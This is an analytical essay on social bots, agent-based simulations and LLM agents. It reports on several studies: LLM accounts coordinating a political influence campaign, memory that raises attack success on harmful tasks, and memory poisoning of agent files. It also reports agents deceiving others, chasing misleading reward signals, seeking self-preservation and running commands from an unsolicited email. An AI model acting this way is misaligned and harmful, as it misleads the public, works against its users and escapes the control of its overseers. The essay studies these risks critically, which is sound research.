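| Negative words | 1.56 | 1.59 | 0.01 |
| Abusive words | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.001 |
| Hashtags | 0.54 | 0.49 | 1.93 |
| Mentions of other accounts | 1.18 | 1.10 | 0.83 |

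The real bots wrote much more like people than the language-model bots did. Most differences between the first two columns are small, and with 200 million users even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. (The abstract of Ng's earlier comparison lists positive words as a habit of bots, but the figures here show people using slightly more of them.)

Ng and Carley attribute the missing abuse to the model's safety training. The lack of positive words is more surprising, because many of the accounts were supposed to be a singer's fans. When the researchers added examples of the desired tone to the prompts, abusive words rose to 0.10 per post, which is within the real range, but positive words reached only 0.53. An operator could therefore remove some of these differences by adding a few sentences to the prompt, and a different model might not show them at all.

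Detection programs gave mixed results. Tiny-BotBuster gave the accounts an average score of 0.36, where 1 means certainly a bot, with a standard deviation of 0.43, so some looked human and others did not. In a much smaller trial in Ng's earlier paper, three open models wrote 20 posts each, which averaged 0.69 on BotHunter, just below the study's cut-off of 0.70.

The generated network was star-shaped, like those of real bots. When the researchers sent 30% of interactions to a community's leader and 10% to random accounts, it looked more like a real network, though its measurements still differed. *Structural Divergence Between the Moltbook AI‐Agent Network and Human Social Networks*, a study of a social network for AI agents, concludes from comparisons like this that realistic language doesn't necessarily produce realistic social structure. The conclusion is plausible, but this experiment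 is weak evidence for it because the model never chose its own contacts.

### The University of Southern California experiment

In an experiment by the University of Southern California and the University of Naples, language models chose whom to interact with as well as what to write. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Ye et al., 2026) describes a simulation of a platform like X with 50 accounts, all run by Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were operators in a political influence campaign, instructed to promote a candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40 were ordinary users with profiles based on real Twitter accounts from the 2020 US election. Half of these users shared the campaign's politics and half opposed it.

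In each of 50 rounds, every account saw up to 100 posts, half from accounts it followed and half from random others. It could then post, comment, repost, follow someone or do nothing. The researchers ran the simulation ten times under each of three conditions:

- **Goal only:** each operator knew the aim of the campaign but not who the other operators were.
- **Teammates:** each operator also had a list of the others' names.
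- **Strategy sessions:** the operators had the names, and every five rounds they also read a summary of their results and made three recommendations each. A separate agent counted the recommendations and sent the five most popular to all of them.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with 500 accounts, 100 of them operators, over 300 rounds. To save computing power, they gave each account a 4% chance of acting in any round, so an average account acted in only 12 rounds. These are the main results:

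| | Goal only | Teammates | Strategy sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50 accounts** | | | |
| Operators' reposts that were of other operators | 83% | 96% | 95% |
| Operators' comments that went to other operators | 47% | 64% | 73% |
| Density of links among operators | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Similarity of operators' posts | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Overlap in what operators reposted | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
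| Original posts with the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Reposts by ordinary users, per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| **500 accounts** | | | |
| Density of links among operators | 0.028 | 0.044 | 0.048 |
| Similarity of operators' posts | 0.861 | 0.909 | 0.898 |
| Overlap in what operators reposted | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

Density is the share of possible links that exist. Ten operators have 90 possible links, counting each direction separately, so a density of 0.75 means about 68 links and 0.90 means 81. The much lower densities in the larger simulation are unsurprising, since 100 operators have 9,900 possible links and each operator acted only about a dozen times. The conditions rank in a broadly similar order at both sizes, although the paper gives no measure of variation for the larger simulation.

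In the university's own account, *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns*, Ballon (2026) writes that the most striking finding was that operators who merely knew who their teammates were coordinated almost as well as those who held strategy sessions. This is true of density but less true of the overlap in reposts, where knowing teammates accounts for 0.03 of the total rise of 0.08 in the small simulation and 0.04 of 0.12 in the large one.

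A bigger problem is that the operators in the second condition received an order as well as names. Their prompt told them that they "must actively coordinate" with the people on the list and that "coordination is not optional". The paper describes the conditions as differing only in the information available, but the prompts in its appendix show otherwise. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of knowing one's teammates from the effect of being ordered to work with them. A fourth condition, with the names but without the order, would have separated the two.

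The order also means that coordination in the second and third conditions was only loosely "emergent", since the operators were told to coordinate. The goal-only condition is more informative about emergence because operators were given no names and no order to help particular accounts. Each operator could repost 49 other accounts, 9 of which were operators, so random choice would have sent about 18% of reposts to other operators. The actual figure was 83%. The operators could probably recognise useful posts because they mentioned the candidate and the hashtag.

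Until the strategy sessions, the operators had no private channel. They coordinated through the public feed, much as ants do through a trail. A repost made a message more visible, which attracted further reposts. One operator in the second condition wrote that it wanted to repost a message because "it has already gained engagement from several teammates". Other research has examined whether AI agents can reach shared conventions or matching prices without an explicit agreement.

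The campaign affected its audience less than it affected the operators. Ordinary users reposted the operators more in the second and third conditions, but they commented no more often (about 0.33 comments per post in every condition), and the operators' audience did not become more varied. Users who already agreed with the campaign adopted the hashtag sooner than those who opposed it.

Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, told Ballon that such automated campaigns are "already technically possible". The experiment supports his claim that the accounts can be automated, but it didn't test whether the campaign would persuade people, because the audience also consisted of language models. Operators also made up a fifth of all accounts, more than in real campaigns, and no moderator could suspend them. But several smaller models struggled to write suitable campaign posts, so a stronger model than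 Llama 3.3 might do better.

The paper recommends that platforms look less at individual posts and more at how accounts behave together. Its figures suggest that this could work, since even operators who knew only the goal had a repost overlap of 0.27, compared with 0.11 among ordinary users. But a candidate's real supporters also repost the same things, so a platform that relied on overlap alone would risk suspending them.

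## What does each kind of agent learn, and where is it kept?

An agent can learn from an experience only if the experience leaves a trace, for example in a table of numbers, a text file or the weights of a language model. Where the trace is kept determines who can read it, how long it lasts and how hard it is to remove.

### Fixed, rewarded and evolved rules

A household in Schelling's model learns nothing. It moves and its neighbours change, but it applies the same threshold in the last step as in the first. Agents in some other agent-based models do learn. *Computational Experiments Meet Large Language Model Based Agents* (Ma, Xue and colleagues, 2024) describes adaptive agents, which revise how they make decisions after seeing the results, and calls them the dominant design in artificial societies today. Given these agents, the survey is too broad when it treats it as a general weakness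 of agent-based models that their agents cannot learn on their own and only carry out predefined rules.

One way to build an adaptive agent is Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that the computer scientist Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. The agent keeps a table with a number, Q, for every action in every situation. Each number estimates how much reward the agent will collect from then on if it takes that action. After acting, the agent corrects the estimate:

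new Q = old Q + α × (r + γ × best next Q − old Q)

Here r is the reward the agent just received, and "best next Q" is the highest number in the table for its current situation. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves.

Suppose an agent on a grid like Sugarscape's moves north and gathers 5 units of sugar. Its table had 20 for that move, and the best move from the new cell has 25. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the experience suggests a value of 5 + 0.9 × 25 = 27.5, which is 7.5 more than the table had. The new entry is 20 + 0.1 × 7.5 = 20.75. If the entry for moving east was 20.5, the agent used to prefer east and now prefers north. (It went north this time only because Q-learning agents try a random move now and then.)

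Everything the agent has learned is in the table, which a modeller can print, copy into another agent or reset to zero. The results can still be surprising. For example, simulated sellers that learn this way sometimes end up with coordinated prices.

Rules can also change between runs of a simulation. Modellers usually write a rule and then see what pattern it produces. Joshua Epstein (2023), in *Inverse Generative Social Science*, starts with the pattern and has a computer search for rules that produce it. The modeller must specify six things:

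- the target pattern
- the pieces from which the program can build rules, such as "fraction of similar neighbours"
- the ways in which the pieces can combine, such as addition or "if–then"
- a measure of how close a result is to the target
- the evolutionary algorithm
- a condition for stopping

The program represents each rule as a tree, with the pieces at the tips and the operations at the branching points. It runs the simulation with each rule and discards the rules whose results are furthest from the target. It makes new rules from the others, either by changing part of a tree (mutation) or by swapping branches between two trees (crossover). Then it tests the new rules the same way.

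One team used this method to look for rules that would produce stable mixed neighbourhoods, the opposite of Schelling's result. The rules could refer to race, the average age in a neighbourhood, the distance of a move or the agent's history of moving. The winning tree still included Schelling's own condition.

Another project searched for rules that would reproduce several decades of data on alcohol consumption in New York State. The best-fitting rule contained square roots nested three deep, while the simplest of the top eight, which used only the satisfaction people get from drinking, fitted worst of the eight. A modeller can avoid unreadable rules by penalising complexity, though this loses some accuracy. Different rules may also produce the same pattern, so Epstein treats a successful rule only as a candidate explanation, which researchers have to check against data on individuals.

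No individual agent needs to learn in this method. An agent can follow its rule during a run as strictly as Schelling's household does, and only the collection of rules that the program keeps from one run to the next improves.

### One correction in three stores

An AI agent can keep information in the model's weights, in the context, or in persistent memory, which is files or databases outside the model. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), compares a trained model to a mathematical function, which returns an output for each input and retains nothing between calls. A chatbot can refer to something from ten minutes ago only because the program around the model puts the earlier messages back into the context. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, by Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), likewise describes learning from the prompt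 as temporary and fine-tuning (further training of the weights) as permanent.

OpenClaw is a personal agent that runs on its owner's computer. According to *ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying agents, it keeps recent interactions in a temporary context and longer-term information in two plain-text files. SOUL.md describes the agent's personality and guidelines, and MEMORY.md holds the knowledge it has accumulated. The program loads both files into the context at startup. According to *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), the agent updates such files as it works, and its owner can also edit them. Anything the agent doesn't write to a file is lost when the session restarts, according to OpenClaw's default instructions.

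Suppose that on Monday a user writes to the coding agent from the earlier examples: "Test 140 isn't broken. This machine lacks a password, so leave that code alone." The three stores treat this correction differently:

| Store | Monday | Tuesday, in a new session | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The message is in the context, and the agent leaves the code alone | Nothing remains | Start a new session |
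| Persistent memory | The agent adds a line to its notes | The program loads the line into the new context | Delete the line and anything based on it |
| Weights | Nothing changes | Nothing has changed, though the developer might later train a new model on the conversation | Retrain the new model or return to the old one |

The context can lose information even before Monday is over. In a long session, the text eventually exceeds what the model can take in, so the program replaces the older part with a summary. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) warns that this can drop a user's instructions or safety constraints. If the summary records only that "the user discussed test 140", the agent may go back and "repair" the code.

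A note in persistent memory has the opposite problem, because it can outlast its usefulness. If someone installs the missing password on Wednesday, the note may cause the agent to ignore a real fault in test 140. A more general note, such as "ignore failures that involve passwords", could hide many faults. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on 683 papers, makes this risk its central point. Information that was harmless when stored can become unsafe when an agent reuses it for longer, more widely or with more authority than the original situation justified.

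The weights could in principle store the correction immediately. Van Duijn and colleagues consider fine-tuning a model on each new piece of information as it arrives, but conclude that in most applications this would take too long for a waiting user. If the developer instead uses the conversation to train a later model, it will be one example among a vast number. The new model might be slightly more inclined to check for missing passwords, but it probably won't contain anything about test 140.

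### The argument on Language Log

Separating these stores settles most of a disagreement from August 2025. In Language Log's *Agentic culture*, the linguist Mark Liberman wrote that AI agents will "learn" from their interactions, and he expected communities of them to develop cultures as a result. A commenter, Chester Draws, replied that nothing about modern AI suggests this, because AI systems learn from their training text, not from interactions. Liberman answered, "This is false," and argued that most computer systems, and most AI systems, change their state when they interact with users, databases or the world, and apply those changes later.

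Draws and Liberman are right about different stores, but neither said which they meant. Draws is right about the weights of a model in ordinary use, which Monday's correction doesn't change. Liberman's claim holds for the context and persistent memory, because an agent with a note about test 140 behaves differently on Tuesday.

Draws and Liberman both slightly overstated their claims. Draws overlooked that developers now train models partly on the models' own attempts at tasks, so some interactions do change the weights, though normally before release. Liberman's standard would cover a payroll program that records a payment and uses the figure the next month, which few people would call learning.

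Chen and colleagues offer more exact terms. A stateful agent keeps information from earlier turns, and an adaptive agent updates that information from experience. A self-evolving agent makes these updates itself while running, and they can change its later behavior. Liberman's remark about computers in general shows only that computers are stateful, but the prediction about AI agents requires those agents to be at least adaptive. Agents such as OpenClaw meet that condition.

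### Does a team learn differently from a single agent?

Sapkota and colleagues distinguish AI agents from agentic AI by how they learn. In one table, they list the learning mechanism of AI agents as "rule-based or supervised" and that of agentic AI as reinforcement learning or meta-learning (learning how to learn new tasks). In another, they say that AI agents might adapt in future, whereas agentic AI already learns from outcomes.

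This doesn't match how developers train current systems. The same paper explains that they train the language models inside AI agents with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of the model's answers supply the reward. Developers also use reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming tasks, where a computer can check the result. A single coding agent built on such a model therefore gets part of its ability from reinforcement learning.

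When the coding agent starts three copies of itself, all four use the same weights and so have the same training history. The table is therefore wrong to imply that the model learned by supervision before it started the copies and by reinforcement afterwards.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied systems that reverse the table's pattern. SEAgent, a single agent that operates a computer, generates harder tasks from its recent failures and updates its own weights through practice. AFlow improves a workflow for several agents by searching through possible arrangements and keeping those that do well in trials, without changing the models' weights.

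Unlike a single agent, a team stores which agent does which job and who reports to whom. Its agents can also share one memory, so a correction given to one reaches the others. Teams and single agents differ in what they store and who can read it, but both can use the same learning methods.

### Agents that rewrite their own memory

Persistent memory lets an agent improve without further training. After a task, the agent writes a short account of what worked, and the program adds that account to the context when a similar task comes up. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested whether this makes agents less safe. They had agents build up experience from harmless tasks only, then gave them harmful tasks and measured the share they carried out (the attack success rate).

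The rate rose for all seven models on all three sets of harmful tasks, although the weights did not change. On BrowserART, a set of harmful tasks for agents that use a web browser, it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

Adding experience also makes the prompt longer, and length alone can affect a model. The researchers therefore ran a second test in which they replaced the experience with extra instructions of the same length. These are the attack success rates on BrowserART, this time for agents that kept adding to their memory as they worked:

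| Model | No experience | With experience | Extra instructions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the memories therefore explains most of the increase. In cases where an agent had switched from safe to unsafe behaviour, the researchers found that the memories mostly described how to get things done and rarely when to stop. A note on how to light a stove is harmless in itself, but it also helps with a request to start a fire. Retrieving more notes at once made the agents even less safe. These models are well behind today's best, so the size of the effect may have changed, but the effect was consistent across very different models, which suggests that it isn't specific to one of them.

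Shao and colleagues found a much larger drop in a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent spent three rounds solving ordinary programming problems and distilling strategies from them. With those strategies in its context, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%, and the success rate of attacks on it rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Refusals fell by more than successful attacks rose because in about a quarter of cases the agent no longer refused, but the test didn't count its response as a successful attack.

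An agent can also learn the wrong goal from its memory. In one example, a customer service agent's records show that refunds coincided with good ratings, so it starts offering refunds nobody requested. Researchers wrote 40 such cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of them, leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the action with the best record even though it was against the interests of the user or the business. The researchers designed these histories to be misleading, so the figure doesn't measure how often this would happen in ordinary use.

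Not every test has found a loss of safety. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports an experiment in which OpenClaw agents could rewrite their own SOUL files while using Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents. The success rate of attacks on these agents fell by between 3.33% and 20%, depending on the model. The report attributes this to what the agents read, since 38% of the top posts and 25% of a wider sample were about safety or attacks. The experiment covered only a few open models and changes to the SOUL file alone.

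These results are compatible if the content of the experience matters more than the ability to store it. A record of completed tasks encourages an agent to complete more tasks, and a forum full of security warnings encourages caution. Similarly, when Zhao and colleagues let agents store refusals as well as completed tasks, the agents carried out fewer harmful requests but also refused more harmless ones. A follow-up study could check whether the Moltbook agents also refused more harmless requests.

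The files have an clear advantage over weights because people can read them. *Layered Mutability* (2026) points out that anyone can compare a prompt's text before and after an edit, and argues that self-modification becomes dangerous when it goes deeper than observers can see. However, readable files help only if somebody reads them. OpenClaw's default SOUL file contains an instruction to tell the user about any change to it, but an agent that can edit the file can also delete that instruction. An attacker who gains access to the file can also alter the agent's behaviour in every later session, a technique that *ASTELD* calls memory poisoning.

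Deleting a line may not be enough to undo a change. By the time the user removes the note about test 140, the agent may have copied it into a saved procedure for running the tests, and other agents may have copied the procedure. Chen and colleagues found plenty of research on keeping bad information out of memory, but little on repairing what an agent has derived from that information, or on whether the problem returns once the agent resumes learning.

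### Four agents on Moltbook

*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of memory outside the laboratory. The study ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each. Four of the agents, all using Gemini 2.5 Flash, covered the four combinations of high or low autonomy with or without persistent memory. The high-autonomy agents had instructions to act on their own judgement, and the low-autonomy agents to check whether each post was necessary, accurate and safe. Another agent, with OpenClaw's default settings, which include memory, was the baseline.

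| Agent | Autonomy | Memory | Words per post or comment | Questions per 100 sentences | Phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences | Communities visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maverick | High | Yes | 89.0 | 18.6 | 6.3 | 8 |
| Drifter | High | No | 66.2 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 5 |
| Sentinel | Low | Yes | 84.5 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4 |
| Ghost | Low | No | 93.2 | 5.3 | 7.0 | 11 |
| Baseline | Default | Yes | 91.9 | 7.8 | 10.8 | 8 |

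Ghost visited the most communities, although its instructions advised against joining new ones without careful thought. Wilson and colleagues suggest that it kept exploring because it had no memory and so couldn't form habits. But Drifter had no memory either and visited only five. Agents with memory visited more communities than those without at high autonomy (8 with memory, 5 without) but fewer at low autonomy (4 with memory, 11 without). Memory may have opposite effects at the two levels of autonomy, but chance could easily produce the same numbers.

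With one agent in each cell, the study can't distinguish between these explanations. Four hundred sessions from the same agent don't solve the problem, because an early visit to a lively community could influence the rest of its week. Running ten agents with Ghost's settings would show whether eleven communities was typical. The same doubt applies to Maverick's questions. Comparisons with the baseline are also weaker because its recurring prompt was to follow its personality file, while the other four had to follow their operational rules.

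The agents "without memory" may still have retained something from earlier sessions. The researchers removed persistent memory by wiping these agents' files and told them to treat each session as a fresh start, but OpenClaw kept one continuous context for each agent across its scheduled runs and summarised the older part when it filled up. The study also averaged its measures over the whole week, so it shows how agents with different configurations behaved but not whether any of them learned. That would require comparing the end of the week with the beginning.

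### What a social bot learns and what its operator changes

The Moltbook agents are also social bots, because software runs their accounts. In the same study, Wilson and colleagues gave four other agents different SOUL files. "Oracle", told to speak rarely and never ask questions, averaged 9.3 words per post or comment, while "Explainer", told to unpack every idea fully, averaged 261.5. Each file was again tested on only one agent, but a 28-fold difference in the direction of the instructions is unlikely to be due to chance. The four agents in the two-by-two design differed far less, ranging from 66 to 93 words.

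The operator wrote those SOUL files, and the agents had no permission to change them. The same is usually true of a scripted bot, whose program learns nothing. If an account that used to repost one politician starts to repost another, somebody has probably changed a line in its script. The operator may well have learned, for example, that the first politician's posts no longer attracted attention, but that knowledge is kept in the operator's head or records.

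A bot can also do this kind of learning itself. If its program tries two wordings of a message, counts the reposts and uses the more successful wording more often, it is learning from reward, much as the sugar-gathering agent does. What it learns is kept as a pair of numbers in the operator's database. In the University of Southern California experiment, the campaign's accounts could learn through their context, because the strategy sessions added a summary of their earlier results to it.

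An edited script and a learning program can look the same to the platform, which sees only that the account's posts have changed. An investigator would need the program, its stored data and a record of the operator's edits to tell them apart. Suspending the account doesn't erase any of these, so the operator can connect a new account to the same database and continue with the wording that worked best.

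## How long does each kind of agent last?

An agent's lifespan depends on what has to persist for it to count as the same agent, which could be a running process, a memory, an account or a version of a model. For example, if a platform suspends a bot and the operator connects a new account to the same database, people could reasonably disagree about whether the old bot has ended.

Suppose a company sets up the coding agent in January to repair failing tests every evening. It works for about twenty minutes each time and keeps notes. In April the company switches it to a newer language model. By July, this one agent has several ages:

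| What has to persist | Age in July | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| A running process | Up to 20 minutes | A final answer, or a limit on time or cost |
| A memory | Six months | Someone deletes the notes |
| An account | Six months | The company closes it, or the service suspends it |
| A model version | Three months | The company switches again, or the developer withdraws the model |

To remove a wrong note about test 140, someone needs to know how far back the agent's memory goes. The safety tests from February examined a model that the agent no longer uses, so anyone relying on them needs to know that the model has changed. The new model also uses notes that the old one wrote, and may interpret them differently.

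Thousands of agents can run on the same model version at once. When a developer withdraws a model, every agent that depends on it has to switch to another model or stop running.

### Birth and death in Sugarscape

Time in an agent-based model passes in steps, and a step stands for whatever period the modeller chooses. Schelling's households have no age, so they last as long as the simulation runs. Agents can die in Epstein and Axtell's Sugarscape, a model of sugar gatherers on a grid.

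Kehoe (2015), in *The Specification of Sugarscape*, translated the rules of Epstein and Axtell's book into precise mathematical notation. In each step of the basic version:

- every agent gets one step older and uses up a fixed amount of sugar, its metabolism
- sugar grows back in each cell, up to that cell's limit
- the agent looks along the grid in four directions, as far as its vision allows, and moves to the nearest free cell with the most sugar
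- it takes all the sugar there

An agent dies when it runs out of sugar or reaches its maximum age. *Wealth Inequality*, a chapter of an online textbook from Runestone Academy, describes a version in which the program picks each agent's maximum age at random between 60 and 100 steps.

For example, an agent might start with 10 units of sugar, a metabolism of 3 units per step and a maximum age of 80 steps. If every cell it reaches holds 2 units, it loses one unit per step and starves at step 10. If the cells hold 4 units, it gains one unit per step and dies of old age at step 80 with 90 units in store.

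The first of these deaths depends on when in a step the program deducts the agent's metabolism, which Kehoe points out Epstein and Axtell's rules don't state. If the program deducts the 3 units first and immediately removes any agent with nothing left, the agent on poor ground dies at step 8, because it begins that step with exactly 3 units. Two programmers following the same book could therefore give the same agent lifespans that differ by a fifth.

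The modeller's rules also determine what happens after an agent dies. Under the replacement rule, the program replaces each dead agent with a new one that has random characteristics and between 5 and 25 units of sugar, so the population stays constant. Runestone Academy explains that if agents never die of old age, the distribution of wealth keeps changing for as long as the simulation runs, but that with finite lives and replacement it settles down, so the modeller can test how it responds to different rules.

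Alternatively, the agents can have children. They become fertile between the ages of 12 and 15. Females stop being fertile between 40 and 50, and males ten steps later. These look like human ages in years, although Kehoe sees no special significance in them. With this rule, the population can grow or die out.

Ng's table gives the lifespan of ABM agents as however long the virtual experiment needs. That description therefore fits Schelling's households better than Sugarscape's agents, whose maximum age is 100. A run of 500 steps spans at least five successive Sugarscape lifetimes. A modeller can also repeat an agent's life exactly by restarting the program with the same random numbers.

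### TerraLingua: the texts outlive their authors

*TerraLingua* (2026), by researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, puts ABM agents that run on language models into a world much like Sugarscape. Each run starts with 20 agents on a 50-by-50 grid. An agent begins with 50 units of energy and gains more by eating. It dies when it runs out of energy or after 100 steps. Its prompt includes how much energy and time it has left. It can use energy to create a child, which inherits a slightly altered copy of its personality.

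Agents can leave texts on the grid, and a text can last forever if its author chooses. Another agent that finds a text can read, change, take or destroy it. Some texts list food locations or propose rules for sharing energy. Others, such as a marker that reads "I will not be forgotten", seem to be about death.

The researchers ran each version of the world five times, for at most 3,000 steps, and stopped early if everyone died. These are some of the averages:

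| Version | Steps the population lasted | Texts per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Main version (scarce food, one step of history in the prompt) | 1,671 | 5.31 |
| Agents can write texts but not read them | 2,251 | 3.29 |
| No guidance beyond the rules of the world | 1,590 | 2.33 |
| Twenty steps of history in the prompt | 755 | 2.84 |
| Twenty steps of history and plentiful food | 419 | 3.70 |
| Instructions to be creative | 108 | 9.62 |

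In the main version, the population lasted almost seventeen times as long as one agent's full life. Texts also built on earlier texts, and the longest chain in each run averaged 175 links, although a language model judged which text had influenced which. In the creative version, agents wrote a great deal but rarely looked for food or had children, so the population barely outlasted its first generation.

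The population lasted longest when no agent could read the texts. The researchers suggest this may be because the agents had less to process. Little accumulated in that version, which was almost inevitable because agents can't build on texts they can't read. More surprisingly, the population lasted less than half as long when the prompt included a longer history, and it ended even earlier when food was also plentiful. Each version was run five times and the runs varied widely, so the order of the closer results could easily change.

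A text can also preserve a mistake or a lie. One agent wrote a warning that food was scarce in the south, and its private reasoning shows that it wanted to keep others away. Such a warning can still mislead agents born after its writer dies, who cannot ask the writer why it is there.

The same thing can happen in an agentic AI system. When the coding agent starts three copies of itself to run 300 tests, the copies may last ten minutes, but their reports stay in the original's context and perhaps in a shared file. If a company replaced every agent in such a team but kept the file, the new agents would inherit the old ones' conclusions. The team's lifespan would then depend more on the file than on any of its members.

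### OpenLife: agents that have to pay their way

Agents outside a simulation don't starve, so *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) used the cost of running a language model as a metabolism. Each call to a model reduced an agent's budget, and an agent that ran out counted as dead. The agents had no assigned task and were supposed to earn the money they needed to keep running. The study built six of them on OpenClaw, a personal agent that keeps its memory in text files, and ran them on the open internet for about twelve weeks, up to mid-June 2026.

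The agents started with a fixed balance of $600, and none earned enough to keep going before it ran out. From 9 May, the researchers kept them running with an allowance of $15 a day. In mid-June, a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays by sami, the first of the six agents. This was the first money any of them had earned on its own, and it was enough to cover eight hours of the allowance.

Masumori and colleagues give two reasons for the failure. Websites are designed for human users and require phone numbers or puzzles to keep programs out, and the agents were much worse at finding problems worth solving than at solving problems they were given. Four of the six agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the other two on GPT-5.4 and a small local model, so newer models may be better at finding problems, though they would still need a phone number.

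The researchers stepped in, so the experiment shows who decides how long such an agent lives, but not how long it would otherwise have lived. A TerraLingua agent dies at step 100 because the program removes it, whereas an OpenLife agent lasted as long as somebody was willing to pay. If an agent's money runs out, its owner can still keep the files and restart it a year later.

OpenLife is also a real example of short sessions joined by a long memory. Each time sami woke, it had to read what it had written before. Early in the experiment, sami rewrote its personality file around a message that began "To the next self who wakes up: good morning." After ten weeks, the main part of its memory contained 2,690 items with 10,210 links between them.

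The agents also devised a test of whether another agent was still the same one, and not a person passing off prompted output as an agent's. An agent had to get through an authentication gateway by itself, show a continuous record of running on its own budget, and obtain signatures from established agents that recognised it. The agents signed hashes of each other's memory, which are short codes that change if the memory changes. A signed hash can prove that nobody has altered a memory since the signing, but not that the agent wrote it without human help. An agent that learns something every day also needs a new signature every day.

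This apparent wish to survive may not have been spontaneous, because Masumori and colleagues had changed the agent's instructions. OpenClaw's default instructions told the agent not to pursue self-preservation. The researchers removed that line and told the agent it was "artificial life" instead. They acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate emergent behavior from the effects of this change.

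### Why a 27-hour time horizon is not a lifespan

News about AI agents often gives a time horizon in hours, which measures the length of the tasks an agent can do rather than how long it runs. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November update from the evaluation group METR, puts the time horizon of public models at up to 27 hours. An agent with a 27-hour time horizon would succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours.

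According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has the agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. The November update added much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

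Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. If a task takes a person 27 hours, an agent working five times as fast would finish it in about five and a half hours, and then its run would end.

A long-lived agent can likewise have a very short time horizon. An account that posts the weather every hour for ten years makes 87,600 posts, but each would take a person about a minute. METR wouldn't add those minutes together, because it treats a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

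A time horizon also doesn't show how long an agent can safely be left alone. METR (2026) cautions that people can't necessarily hand over every task shorter than an agent's 50% horizon, because some are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks near its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent based on GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

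As agents become able to finish longer tasks, people have more reason to leave them running overnight or for a week. But the owner decides how long an agent runs, and a capable agent can still stop after one answer.

### Bots that fall silent or change purpose

In Ng's table, a social bot lasts as long as its operator chooses, unless the platform ends it early. That is right for the account, but an account can stay online without doing anything. All six OpenLife agents post publicly on X, so they are social bots as well as AI agents. If the researchers stopped paying for sami, its account would stay online with all its old posts. Other users couldn't tell whether sami had died, was saving money or had nothing to post.

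An account has at least two ages, the time since its creation and the total time it has been active. If a bot posted for a month, was inactive for three years and then posted for a week, its account is more than three years old but has been active for only about five weeks. The difference matters to a platform that treats old accounts as more trustworthy, because an operator can create accounts now and leave them unused until they look established.

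The program behind an account can change while the account stays the same. Suppose a bot has posted earthquake warnings for five years and has 50,000 followers. If its operator sells the account, the buyer can use it to promote a cryptocurrency that afternoon. The account keeps its name, followers and creation date, so its age and past reliability are a poor guide to what it will post next.

These possibilities make it hard to measure how long bots survive. A researcher who starts with the accounts that exist today misses every bot already suspended, so the average age comes out too high. Detection software adds another bias because inactive accounts give it little to examine. A better study would pick a group of accounts at creation and follow all of them, recording suspensions, periods of inactivity and changes of subject separately.

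### Agents left running

An AI agent whose task ends with an answer stops by itself. OpenClaw agents have no natural last step, because a schedule called a "heartbeat" wakes them even when nobody has sent a message.

OpenLife had a mild version of this problem. At first, the heartbeat woke sami every five minutes, and dozens of times a night the agent did nothing but go back to sleep. Each wake-up cost only a few cents, but together they used up most of the daily budget. Masumori and colleagues saw this in the logs and lengthened the interval. If sami's owners had lost interest, this could have continued every night until the money ran out.

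The coding agent could do more damage than that. Suppose the employee who set it up leaves the company in August, and nobody else knows the agent exists. It still runs every evening, with permission to change the code and with notes about a project that the company has since reorganised, and nobody reads its reports. It might wrongly reverse a change that staff had made to a test on purpose, and they would have to work out where the edit came from before they could stop the next one.

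Outsiders can also exploit an agent that nobody is watching. Another OpenLife agent, liv, received an unsolicited email containing an API key, a kind of password for programs, and ran a command with it before checking who had sent the email. No catastrophe followed, and the agents afterwards began to record how much they trusted each contact. An abandoned agent with access to email would go on reading whatever arrived, and nobody would notice if it ran a command it shouldn't have.

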